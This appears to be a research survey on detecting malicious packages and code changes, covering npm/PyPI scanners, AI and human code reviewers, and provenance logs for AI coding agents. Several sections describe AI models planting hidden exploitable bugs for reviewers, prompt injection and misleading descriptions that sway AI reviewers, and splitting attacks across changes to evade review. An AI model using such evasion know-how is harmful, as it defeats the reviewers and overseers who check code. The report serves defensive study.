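For node-ipc, the system pointed to scrambled code and suspicious imports. The two-stage design keeps the estimated cost to about 2.5 cents for a median-sized package. The system detected 95.5% of the confirmed malicious packages in Datadog's own collection. Datadog says the false-alarm rate for packages is low but does not give a number.

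### Eleven tools on the same npm packages

In an independent comparison, Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions, nearly all from 2021 to 2025, and on 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. The malicious versions came from five research collections and security advisories. npm had deleted the versions named in the advisories, so the researchers recovered them from mirrors.

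The table shows seven of the tools, one of them in two modes. The last column is calculated from the study's reported precision and recall.

| Tool | How it judges | Malicious versions caught | Popular packages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Any sensitive function call | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, running the code | Behavior in isolation | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| IntelGuard | AI model with examples of known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
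| GuardDog | Rules, including data flow | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| ProfMal | Machine learning on a graph of the package's behavior | 77.5% | 1.7% |
| SAP, decision-tree version | Machine learning on statistics about the files | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| GENIE | Very strict data-flow rules | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | AI model without examples | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Packj catches almost all malware because it flags almost every package. GENIE and SAP rarely flag a harmless package but miss a third or more of the malware. Combining tools helps only if they miss different malicious packages. If a package is flagged whenever either IntelGuard or MalPacDetector, a machine-learning tool, flags it, detection rises to 97.2%, but there are roughly twice as many false alarms as with IntelGuard alone.

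IntelGuard and SocketAI both used the small AI model GPT-4.1 mini, but their detection rates differed by 49 percentage points. IntelGuard, the subject of *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), cuts a package into slices and shows the model known malware similar to each slice. If the model judges any slice malicious, IntelGuard flags the whole package. SocketAI instead prompts the model to challenge its own earlier findings, which often made it withdraw correct ones. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a research paper, so its result doesn't apply to the company Socket's commercial scanner, which flagged the malicious axios dependency. Either method might also do better with a more capable model.

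Several features of the dataset probably make the best scores too high. Three experts checked the malicious packages by hand, but they looked mainly at the code that GuardDog and OSSGadget, another tested tool, had flagged. They discarded 1,367 packages as harmless, possibly including some with malicious code that neither tool had flagged. Datadog also supplied 935 of the roughly 9,500 candidate versions and may have found some of them with GuardDog. IntelGuard's examples come from more than 8,000 threat reports, which might describe some of the packages in the dataset.

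The choice of harmless packages may instead make the last column too pessimistic for a whole registry, because popular packages contain more code and trigger more false alarms than typical ones.

The most important limitation is that much of the malware in the collection comes from campaigns that published the same harmful code under many names, often names that resemble a popular package. Such packages have no history of legitimate releases and often contain little code besides the malware. Guo and colleagues don't report separate results for takeovers of trusted packages, so their detection rates may not apply to an attack like the one on axios.

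### What the tools missed

In 21.2% of the malicious versions, the attack was entirely in the install script, with no malicious JavaScript in any file. Cline 2.3.0 was an attack of this kind. Tools that analyze only JavaScript miss these attacks, but a rule that flags every install script also flags legitimate build tools.

GuardDog does well here because it looks for install scripts, but it depends heavily on that signal. Two of its 22 rules, for install scripts and suspicious links, produced over 90% of its detections. An older comparison, *DONAPI* (2024), found that 972 of GuardDog's 1,052 detections were based only on the presence of a scripts field. An attacker who puts the malware in code that runs later, as in the dforge-mcp attack, avoids that signal. GuardDog caught only 7% of the packages that built and ran code at runtime.

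Even IntelGuard caught only 62.5% of packages that tampered with web pages, compared with 98.5% of those that sent out stolen data. Tools also had trouble recognizing credential theft because legitimate login libraries use the same functions.

Some tools became less effective as malware changed. SAP detected 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% of malware from 2023. The newer malware was shorter and simpler, so it looked more like ordinary software, though attackers weren't hiding their code any better. IntelGuard's detection rate stayed above 91% throughout those years.

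Four fifths of the malicious versions used no evasion technique. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm packages not being scanned before publication. They now are, which gives attackers a reason to disguise their code. Scanners could therefore catch a smaller share of future malware than they did in this collection.

### From a test collection to a live registry

Almost half the packages in the npm study were malicious, while on a real registry malware is rare. This changes how many alerts are worth investigating. Suppose a scanner catches a share *d* of malicious releases and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and a share *p* of all releases is malicious. Then:

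share of alerts that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the npm study, GuardDog detected 89.9% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged 2.5% of benign ones. Because 47% of the packages were malicious, 97% of its alerts were real. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) found 216 malicious releases (0.23%) among the 91,949 they collected from PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. If GuardDog had the same detection and false-alarm rates there, only about 8% of its alerts would be real. This is only an illustration, since GuardDog's rates come from a different registry, but it shows why a false-alarm rate of 2.5% is too high for scanning every release.

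PyPI's maintainers introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms. In interviews that Montaruli and colleagues cite, the maintainers said they had about 20 minutes a week for such alerts.

Montaruli and colleagues therefore built a machine-learning scanner with an adjustable threshold. The table shows its results on the live PyPI releases.

| Maximum false-alarm rate | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | Share of alerts that were real |
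|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the maintainers would get about two false alarms a day, which they have time to review, but the scanner would miss more than half of the malware. The true share may be higher, because the list of malicious releases came only from two public databases and the researchers' own detectors, so malware that nobody noticed counts as harmless.

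A company that scans only its own dependencies can use a more sensitive setting. At the 10% setting, the scanner raised 46 false alarms on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used, slightly more than one a day. None of those packages was attacked during the trial, so the trial didn't test whether the scanner detects attacks.

The live results also show that benchmarks can overstate how much malware a scanner catches. With false alarms limited to 1%, an earlier version of the scanner caught 95% of the malware in a standard benchmark but only about 69% on live PyPI data from late 2024. Training on those live releases helped it reach 83% in the later trial. When the researchers rewrote the malicious packages to hide their purpose, detection on the benchmark fell from 95% to 24%, though training on such examples raised it to 87%.

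### False alarms and explanations from AI models

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 AI models with different instructions and settings. The models rarely missed malware, but in 51% of the combinations of model and settings, more than half of the flagged packages were harmless. GPT-4.1 did much better than the others, making almost no mistakes.

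This test used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, and the models saw one file from each. The researchers also chose small harmless packages to match the malware. The false-alarm rates could be quite different for ordinary packages, and GPT-4.1's near-perfect score is weak evidence.

Adding a few worked examples to the instructions made most models much worse. Their average F1 score, which is lowered by both misses and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell from 0.74 to 0.23. IntelGuard's examples seem to have helped, perhaps because it picks ones that resemble the code under review.

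The models were worse at explaining their verdicts. In a larger test on 370 malicious packages, they identified on average 41% of the signs of malice that experts had marked, and often reported signs that weren't there. A reviewer who receives an AI alert should therefore read the code and not rely on the explanation alone.

### Tests on malicious updates

Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, studied the harder case of malicious updates to existing packages. Their system compares each release with the previous version, removes formatting and repeated code, and gives an AI model only what is new. This input is about 95% smaller than the whole package. The evaluation used 46 real malicious updates and 2,000 ordinary ones, half of them to the most depended-on packages.

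| System | Malicious updates caught | Ordinary updates wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 46 of 46 | 8 of 2,000 (0.4%) |
| With GPT-4-Turbo | 46 of 46 | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| With Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 of 46 | 75 of 2,000 (3.8%) |
| RogueOne, a data-flow tool | 39 of 44 | 124 of 1,840 (6.7%) |

RogueOne's totals are smaller because it failed to finish on some updates.

The perfect detection rate needs several qualifications. The researchers used a separate program to turn each model's written answer into a yes or no, and they had trained it on answers about all 46 malicious updates, which left none for an independent test. This probably matters less than if the models themselves had been trained on those updates, because the program classified the answers and not the code. The attacks were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Of the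 46 updates, 33 stole data that people typed into web forms, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is more convincing. It was even lower for popular packages, where GPT-4o flagged only one update in 1,000. But npm receives about 674,000 updates a month, so a 0.4% rate would still produce roughly 2,700 false alarms.

Wyss and colleagues then ran the GPT-4o version on live updates to popular packages for almost three months. It examined 7,661 updates and flagged seven. Three were false alarms, and four were updates to a video-downloading tool with scrambled code, which was suspicious but not clearly malicious. The trial shows that the workload is manageable, but it caught no confirmed attack, so it doesn't show how well the scanner detects attacks.

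To save money, the live trial skipped updates that changed no code or scripts, such as those that only changed dependencies, so it would probably have skipped axios 1.14.1, whose only important change was an added dependency. The researchers expected to catch a harmful dependency when they scanned the dependency itself, since anything a popular package uses soon becomes popular too. But `plain-crypto-js`, the dependency axios added, was a day old and had almost no users until then. PyGuard, the Python scanner that *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes, also can't detect an attack whose malicious code is in another package. A scanner needs to follow new dependencies to catch this kind of attack.

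Wyss and colleagues also found disguises that got malicious updates past all three models. Some malware carries text meant to mislead AI analysts, but when the researchers added such text to malicious updates, every model treated it as a further sign of malice.

### Running a package the way a program uses it

*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) tests a package by running it. To catch malware that stays inactive during installation, it first reads the user's program to find which of the package's functions the program uses. An AI model writes a short test that calls those functions, and Preflight runs the test in isolation on the new version and, where possible, on an earlier one. It then lists new network connections, file changes, program launches and attempts to read secrets. Fixed rules label the package suspicious if it shows one serious new behavior and malicious if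 it shows two.

| Package and use | Compared with an earlier version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, creating a model | Yes | Malicious |
| ctx 0.2.2, creating its main object | Yes | Malicious |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, as a client | Yes | Clean |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, as a proxy server | Yes | Malicious |
| DurableTask | No | Malicious |

Ultralytics 8.3.41 is the most useful case for comparing provenance checks with content review. It had a valid attestation from the project's own workflow, but Preflight detected it contacting a new server and starting a new program. Ultralytics and ctx both appeared clean in tests that imported them without calling any functions.

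The LiteLLM result is harder to interpret because the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the proxy server, so a program that used LiteLLM only as a client didn't run it. The clean verdict is correct for that program, but most users would still want to know that they had installed malware. The researchers had planned only the client test and added the proxy test as an exploration, so Preflight caught three of the four attacks under the original plan.

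The DurableTask verdict rested on three network connections, two of which belonged to the sandbox. Under Preflight's rules, the third alone would have made the package only suspicious.

Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still get this result about one time in twenty, so the test can't show that Preflight is precise enough for a registry. Preflight is meant for a single program's dependencies, where a somewhat higher false-alarm rate would be tolerable than in a registry.

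### How quickly scanners raise an alert

The fastest published detection times all come from firms that sell scanners or related security products. Datadog says it detected the malicious node-ipc release within 5 minutes and told its customers less than 50 minutes later. StepSecurity reports 14 minutes for Cline, and Snyk reports 6 minutes for the TanStack packages. Firms have a reason to publicize their quickest detections, so these times don't show what is typical. For example, Datadog's crawler runs every 10 minutes, so a release that appears just after one run waits almost 10 minutes before the scan begins.

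Academic studies usually measure analysis time, which is short. GuardDog took 2.6 seconds per package in the npm study, and Wyss and colleagues' system took a median of 11.6 seconds. So most of the delay must come from noticing the release, confirming the alert and getting the registry to act.

Some malware goes unnoticed for much longer. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. The scan found 113 previously unreported malicious packages, and PyPI removed 109 of them. Averages based only on quickly caught attacks leave out such packages.

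npm's scan before publication removes most of the delay, but none of these studies tested it, so its detection and false-alarm rates remain unknown.

### Provenance and publisher records as inputs

Some scanners already check publication records as well as content. Endor Labs' AI-based scanner, which flagged the malicious Cline release, compares the code and metadata of each release with those of the previous version, according to Plate. A talk at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference described a scanner with a separate AI model for package descriptions, contributor details and author behavior.

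Neither Plate nor the studies above measure how much the publication records added. The closest figure comes from Datadog's scanning of proposed code changes. Adding the second stage, which can check an author's account history, reduced false alarms from 17 to none on 690 test changes. But that stage also used a stronger model and could read more of the code, so the result doesn't show how much the account history contributed.

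*AgentGuard* (2026) shows the risk of relying on metadata. The tool looks for packages whose names imitate popular ones, using 14 metadata features and four content features. When the researchers altered the metadata that an attacker could fake, a version without the content features caught 16 to 19 percentage points less of the malware. Much of this metadata, such as a link to a source repository, is easy to invent. A signed identity is harder to fake, although attackers can still sign a package from their own repository.

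Missing provenance is a useful signal only for packages that used to have it, and Santos-Grueiro found that these were a minority of the packages attacked on npm.

For that minority, the best use of provenance may be to decide how closely to examine each release. Schmid and colleagues suggest using warning signs to make this choice, because deep analysis of every dependency takes too many resources. In Montaruli and colleagues' trial, raising the false-alarm limit from 0.1% to 1% nearly doubled detection but produced almost ten times as many false alarms. A registry could use the more sensitive setting only for releases that have lost their usual provenance. Such releases are uncommon, so this should add few false alarms, though nobody has tested it.

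A scanner that counted valid provenance as evidence that a package was safe would have been more likely to pass the malicious TanStack packages, whose provenance was as good as that of the real ones.

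## Human and AI reviewers of code changes

Most malware scanners examine finished packages. Reviewing code before it is merged can stop harmful changes earlier, and it is the usual check on code from AI agents. In recent tests, AI reviewers caught from about a sixth to nearly all of the deliberately harmful changes. The results varied with the kind of flaw, the amount of code under review and probably the reviewer's instructions.

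### People miss flaws they aren't looking for

Experiments from before AI agents wrote much code show that developers often overlook security flaws in review. In one experiment, reported in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), several developers missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability. Many could find it once the researchers warned them it was there, so they knew enough to spot it but hadn't been looking for it.

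*Less is More* (2022) tested the effect of instructions on code reviewers in an online experiment. One group had no special instructions, another had instructions to focus on security, and two more had those instructions plus a security checklist. Developers with the security instructions were eight times more likely to detect vulnerabilities than those without. In everyday work, nobody tells reviewers which change contains a flaw, so they are probably closer to the group without instructions.

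In a 2021 study, Wu and Lu at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of Linux and presented them as useful contributions. The patches partly got past review, according to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the XZ attacker, the researchers had not spent years earning the maintainers' trust.

### AI reviewers and accidental flaws

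By 2024, AI models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than unaided people, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts that people working with such a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

Current AI reviewers can open other files and run code, but they still miss many ordinary mistakes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

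| Model | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) | Mean cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six incoming Django patches of this kind is wrong. At that rate, 83% of patches would be correct without a reviewer, compared with 91% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort.

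The miss rate may be overstated, because the stricter tests sometimes require more than the task did. An AI model classified the tested behavior as clearly required by the task for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and as not required for 32. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable approvals. The patches were also functionally wrong, not necessarily insecure. Shen works for a company whose product runs an AI review before every push, but the results do little to promote it.

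Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested whether reviewers blocked changes with security flaws, and whether they did so for the right reason. The researchers rebuilt the flawed changes from incomplete fixes and other real vulnerabilities. They call these changes malicious, but no attacker wrote them, so the results mostly concern accidental flaws. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 flawed changes but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16.

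CodeRabbit did worst when the problem was a missing safeguard, such as a check that a user owns the data they request. It blocked 9 of 14 such changes but identified the missing safeguard in only 3. It also identified none of the 7 flaws that required evidence from files the change didn't touch. If a developer fixes only what the reviewer reported and resubmits the change, the vulnerability it missed may get through.

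Chen and colleagues' own tool, PRGuard, identified 22 of the 31 vulnerabilities when it used the model DeepSeek v4-pro. It identified more than CodeRabbit only because of the 12 vulnerabilities that PRGuard had originally discovered. Each tool identified 12 of the other 19. PRGuard wrongly blocked 4 of 50 harmless changes with DeepSeek and 5 with GPT-5.5. CodeRabbit wrongly blocked none, but the researchers tested it on only six harmless changes.

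### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI automatically reviews every change to its own code with a version of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accept some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want the reviewer to report findings that maximize:

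P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The expression is positive if the reviewer is at least 21% sure. If the possible flaw is a backdoor that would take up a thousand hours, the threshold falls to about 0.03%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a reviewer set up for ordinary bugs can report far too few possible cases of sabotage. OpenAI lets projects adjust the balance through their instructions to the reviewer.

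In a human evaluation on recent open-source changes, GPT-5 found many important problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved it further.

In October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it doesn't show how many flaws the system missed. OpenAI gives no detection rate for deliberately planted flaws.

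### Bugs hidden on purpose

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, measured this with newer models. They had six AI models hide exploitable memory bugs in maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Three AI reviewers then examined each change and repaired any defects they found. The researchers reran the attacker's exploit on the repaired code and counted an attack as caught if the exploit no longer worked. The table shows how often the exploit still worked.

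| Attacker's task | Valid attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, from a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| One change, with the project's real fix available | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| A bug hidden in 50 to 199 real commits | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| All | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% |

These rates may be better than those of everyday review because the prompt told the reviewers to look for exploitable memory bugs, though it also said that most changes were safe. The instructions in the human experiment similarly directed attention to security.

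In another way, the test was stricter than ordinary review. It counted a miss if a reviewer rejected a change but repaired the wrong code, whereas many projects don't merge rejected changes. Of GPT-6-Sol's 100 misses, 79 were of this kind. If the project had dropped every change GPT-6-Sol rejected, at most 21 of the 1,088 attacks (about 2%) would have got through. For Sonnet 5, the figure would still have been up to about 12%, because it usually approved the attacks it missed.

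But GPT-6-Sol's report rarely named the planted code in those 79 cases, so it may have rejected the changes for unrelated reasons. A reviewer that often does this would also reject many harmless changes. Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear whether GPT-6-Sol is better at detecting planted code or just rejects more changes overall.

Reviewers caught more attacks when they ran code. When the attacker had the real fix available, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of attacks if it only read the code and 94% if it ran something. Writing a new test had the strongest correlation with catching an attack, though a reviewer that already suspects a problem is also more likely to write one. Running the project's existing tests didn't help. They usually passed despite the bug, and reviewers that missed an attack had run them more often than those that caught it.

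Large amounts of harmless code made attacks harder to find. Sonnet 5 caught 90% of 143 attacks when it saw only the altered commits and those that depended on them, but 80% of the same attacks when it saw the full history. In over a third of the attacks it missed in the full history, it had not looked at any of the planted lines.

In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) found a larger drop. They built 208 attacks on ten projects, nearly all Python web software, and split each attack across several changes. They tested six combinations of reviewer and model, including versions of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. The reviewers detected 50–60% of the attacks when they reviewed one change at a time, but only 16–22% when they reviewed a whole series together. Splitting an attack across changes made a difference of at most five percentage points by itself.

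A project worried about attacks spread over several changes should therefore keep reviewing each change individually, although it could add one large review. Detection rates may have been lower than in Yang and colleagues' study because Wang and colleagues left the reviewers' ordinary instructions unchanged. The type of flaw may also have mattered, since problems with permissions or payments don't crash a program the way memory bugs can.

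### What the reviewer hears about a change

An AI reviewer usually sees a title, a description and an author's name along with the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such context changes the reviewer's verdict. They showed eight models the same code with either an alarming or a reassuring statement. For example, they described the code's author either as a newly hired junior developer or as a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team.

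For each model, the table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of the 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions it flagged after the alarming statement. A negative number means it flagged fewer.

| Change in context | Five open models | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior developer instead of security engineer | 13 to 24 | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| Task of finding violations instead of confirming compliance | 15 to 30 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
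| Earlier analysis said "vulnerable" instead of "safe" | −9 to 41 | −9 | 28 | 4 |

Claude's verdicts differed little on average between junior and senior authors, but some individual verdicts changed. Claude caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was junior and 15 others only when the author was senior.

The alarming statements made the models flag more of the vulnerable functions, but also more of the corrected versions, by about as much, so the models didn't get better at recognizing vulnerabilities. Roughly half of the functions they flagged were harmless, which is little better than guessing, since half the code in the set was vulnerable. A reviewer that can investigate the whole repository might depend less on such hints than these models, which judged isolated functions and could give only a ten-word explanation.

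A longer description can contain more misleading claims. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that persuasive descriptions could get AI reviewers to approve known vulnerabilities. They also found that hiding the description, commit message and comments restored detection, except where the reviewer missed the flaw anyway. Evidence on comments within the code is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study in which false safety claims in comments misled AI detectors. It also cites a test on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

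Metadata can mislead reviewers as well as help them. A verified account history might be useful, but a commit's author name is easy to fake, as in the TanStack attack. A project could withhold the author's name from an AI reviewer without losing much. Withholding the description would do more harm, because a reviewer needs to know the task to recognize code that doesn't belong to it, which is the main clue that someone has hijacked an agent. The project could have the code reviewed once without the description and once with it, and have a person examine any disagreement.

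### Review after output doubled

AI reviewers are also taking over work that people no longer have time to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer.

By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Developers' own AI use explains an increase of about 1.5 times, and the researchers could not determine how much of the rest was due to AI. Total changes had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

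| Share of all changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Nearly a third of changes had no human review, and most human review was approval without comment. AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, once the researchers accounted for author, month and size. They took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review.

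The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that the reversal rate can miss defects. It is especially weak evidence about hidden vulnerabilities, because nobody reverses a change for a flaw they haven't noticed. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may have changed less.

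Public projects show a similar but less certain pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Changes with traces of AI authorship were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

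Human reviewers now often use AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers had used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Interviews suggest that the growing number of changes encourages them to use AI. SLSA's highest source level requires approval from people, but an approval record doesn't show whether the person read the code or relied on an AI summary.

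### Reviewers built on the author's model

If the same AI model writes and reviews a change, it might miss its own mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) presents this as a hypothesis based on a rule of probability. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their errors are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. That share rises to nearly 10% if they have the same blind spots, because the second reviewer catches almost none of the flaws the first one missed.

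Yang and colleagues' results provide a partial test of whether different models' errors are independent. GPT-6-Sol caught most (69%) of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, so the two models together let through about 4.4% of all attacks. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 1.3%. Even models from different companies therefore have overlapping errors, perhaps because some attacks are hard for any reviewer.

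When the attacker had the project's real fix, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, two models from the same company, missed mostly the same attacks. Their reported agreement and miss rates imply that Opus caught about three in ten of those Sonnet missed. When attackers hid bugs in a long history, the two models missed mostly different attacks.

Sonnet 5 was also one of the attackers, but it did not miss its own attacks unusually often. In long histories, it missed 37% of attacks by the open model GLM 5.3 and between 14% and 28% of attacks by each of the other attackers, including itself. These results provide little evidence about accidental flaws, because a model that introduces a flaw by mistake, rather than deliberately as an attacker does, may make the same mistake when it reviews the code.

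OpenAI has the most direct evidence on ordinary code, because the same underlying model both writes and reviews changes as Codex. Developers acted on 46% of the Codex reviewer's comments on changes that Codex wrote entirely, compared with 53% on human-written changes. In a separate test, the reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less compute.

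Both differences are consistent with shared blind spots, but neither proves them. Codex's code might be harder for any model to review, or developers might respond differently to comments on it. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. They also watch for signs that the model has learned to evade its own checks, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

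Shared training data could be one cause of shared errors. Shen and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write the official Django fixes from the problem descriptions alone. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the descriptions didn't contain, which suggests it had seen many of the fixes in training. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that seemed to rely on such memories and 46% in the others. Harder patches might explain the higher rate, but a model that remembers a fix may also misread a similar patch as matching that fix.

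A better test would give the same flawed changes to three reviewers, one using the model that wrote them, one using a related model and one using an unrelated model. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes this experiment for future research. Public data can't replace it, because GitHub's records may show which products wrote and reviewed a change but rarely show which models those products used.

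## Records of how an AI agent made a change

The name of the model is only one of the facts about an agent that ordinary records leave out. Suppose an agent adds a feature to an online shop's software, and a maintainer merges and releases it. An investigator who has the commit and the build attestation still doesn't know:

- which model wrote the code, and which harness ran it (the program that gives a model its instructions and carries out its commands)
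- what the user asked for, and what else the agent read
- which tools the agent used, and what they returned
- whether anyone approved the agent's actions

Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog, that a prompt injection, a malicious tool or a bypassed approval can affect the code an agent writes without any sign of it in the diff. A reviewer can ask a colleague about an odd change months later, but an agent's session ends, and the same request may take a different path on the next run. If someone hijacked the agent, a record of the session may be the only place where the attacker's instructions appear.

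### What coding agents record today

Most coding agents keep some record, but how much of it is included in the commit depends on the product and its settings. The table compares three products.

| Agent | Label in the commit | Session record | What a user can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Copilot as author, the person who started the task as co-author | A log, linked from every commit | A user can archive a cloud session but not delete it |
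| Anthropic's Claude Code | A co-author line that names the model | A link, in commits from cloud or remotely controlled sessions | The label and the link |
| OpenAI's Codex | A co-author line, if an optional feature is on | A history file | The label and the history |

Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers. Its commits have linked to its session logs since March 2026, when GitHub announced the feature in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The logs show the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. In April, the agent began to sign its commits, which GitHub marks as "Verified". Before then, it couldn't work at all in repositories that require signatures, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026).

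An impostor can copy an agent's name, as the TanStack attacker did with `claude`, but not Copilot's signature. A "Verified" mark is therefore good evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. The mark doesn't show who influenced the agent, because if an issue title hijacked Copilot, as one could hijack Cline's agent, its commit would still be "Verified".

Claude Code's label gives the name of the model in use at the time of the commit, or just "Claude" if Claude Code can't confirm the version. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, users can replace this text with anything or leave it blank. The session link has a further weakness, because Claude Code tells the model to add it and a hijacked model might not comply.

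As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* listed Codex's co-author line as off by default, so a commit that Codex wrote could look exactly like a person's.

A missing label therefore isn't evidence that a person wrote the code. Rules such as SLSA's require more human review when an agent submits a change under its own account. A project can't use labels to decide which changes need that review, because the people and agents it most wants to check can leave the labels out.

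An organization can require fuller records. Claude Code supports hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set points, such as before every tool call. Developer and project settings files can't remove a logging hook that a company deploys through its managed settings. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, found hooks, approvals or activity logs in most of the major coding agents, and notes that GitLab also records sessions of outside agents that connect through its tools. But Koch concludes that the products' documentation mainly explains how to run, restrict and observe an agent, and doesn't define what a particular log or approval may be used to prove.

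### JFrog's proposal, worked through

Kainan and Hershman propose Agentic Process Evidence, a format that would turn these scattered logs into a signed record that a machine can check before it accepts a change. In their main example, ticket FIN-3678 is a request to limit how often a program can send orders to a shop's server. A developer, Ada, gives the task to an agent in the code editor Cursor, which runs the model Claude Opus 4.8.

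1. **Session log.** A recorder attached to the harness writes down each event with its time. At 08:51:02 it logs Ada's prompt. The agent then reads the company's development guidelines, asks an MCP server for the shop's list of web addresses, and writes a file called `rate_limit.py`. At 08:52:01 it reports that it has added the limit.
2. **Link to the commit.** Two more sessions follow. The commit has no identifier yet, so the recorder groups the sessions under a name based on Ada's branch. At 09:10:44 the commit `bf02510` exists, and the recorder can tie the sessions to it.
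3. **Signed statement.** The recorder uploads the three logs to a registry and signs an in-toto statement about the commit. The statement lists the harness, model, tools, guidelines, ticket, owner and reviewer, and it gives the location and digest of each log.
4. **Policy check.** A separate AI model reads the logs and compares them with the company's written policies. It signs its own verdict, which in the example is that the sessions followed all three policies.
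5. **Gate.** Before the company merges or deploys the commit, a gate fetches the evidence. It checks that an authorized signer produced it, that it concerns this exact commit, and that the logs still match their digests. It then applies the company's rules, such as a list of approved models. If the evidence is missing or fails a check, the gate refuses the change.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong on GitHub because GitHub counts a skipped required check as satisfied. Kainan and Hershman therefore warn that the evidence check must fail when it finds no record.

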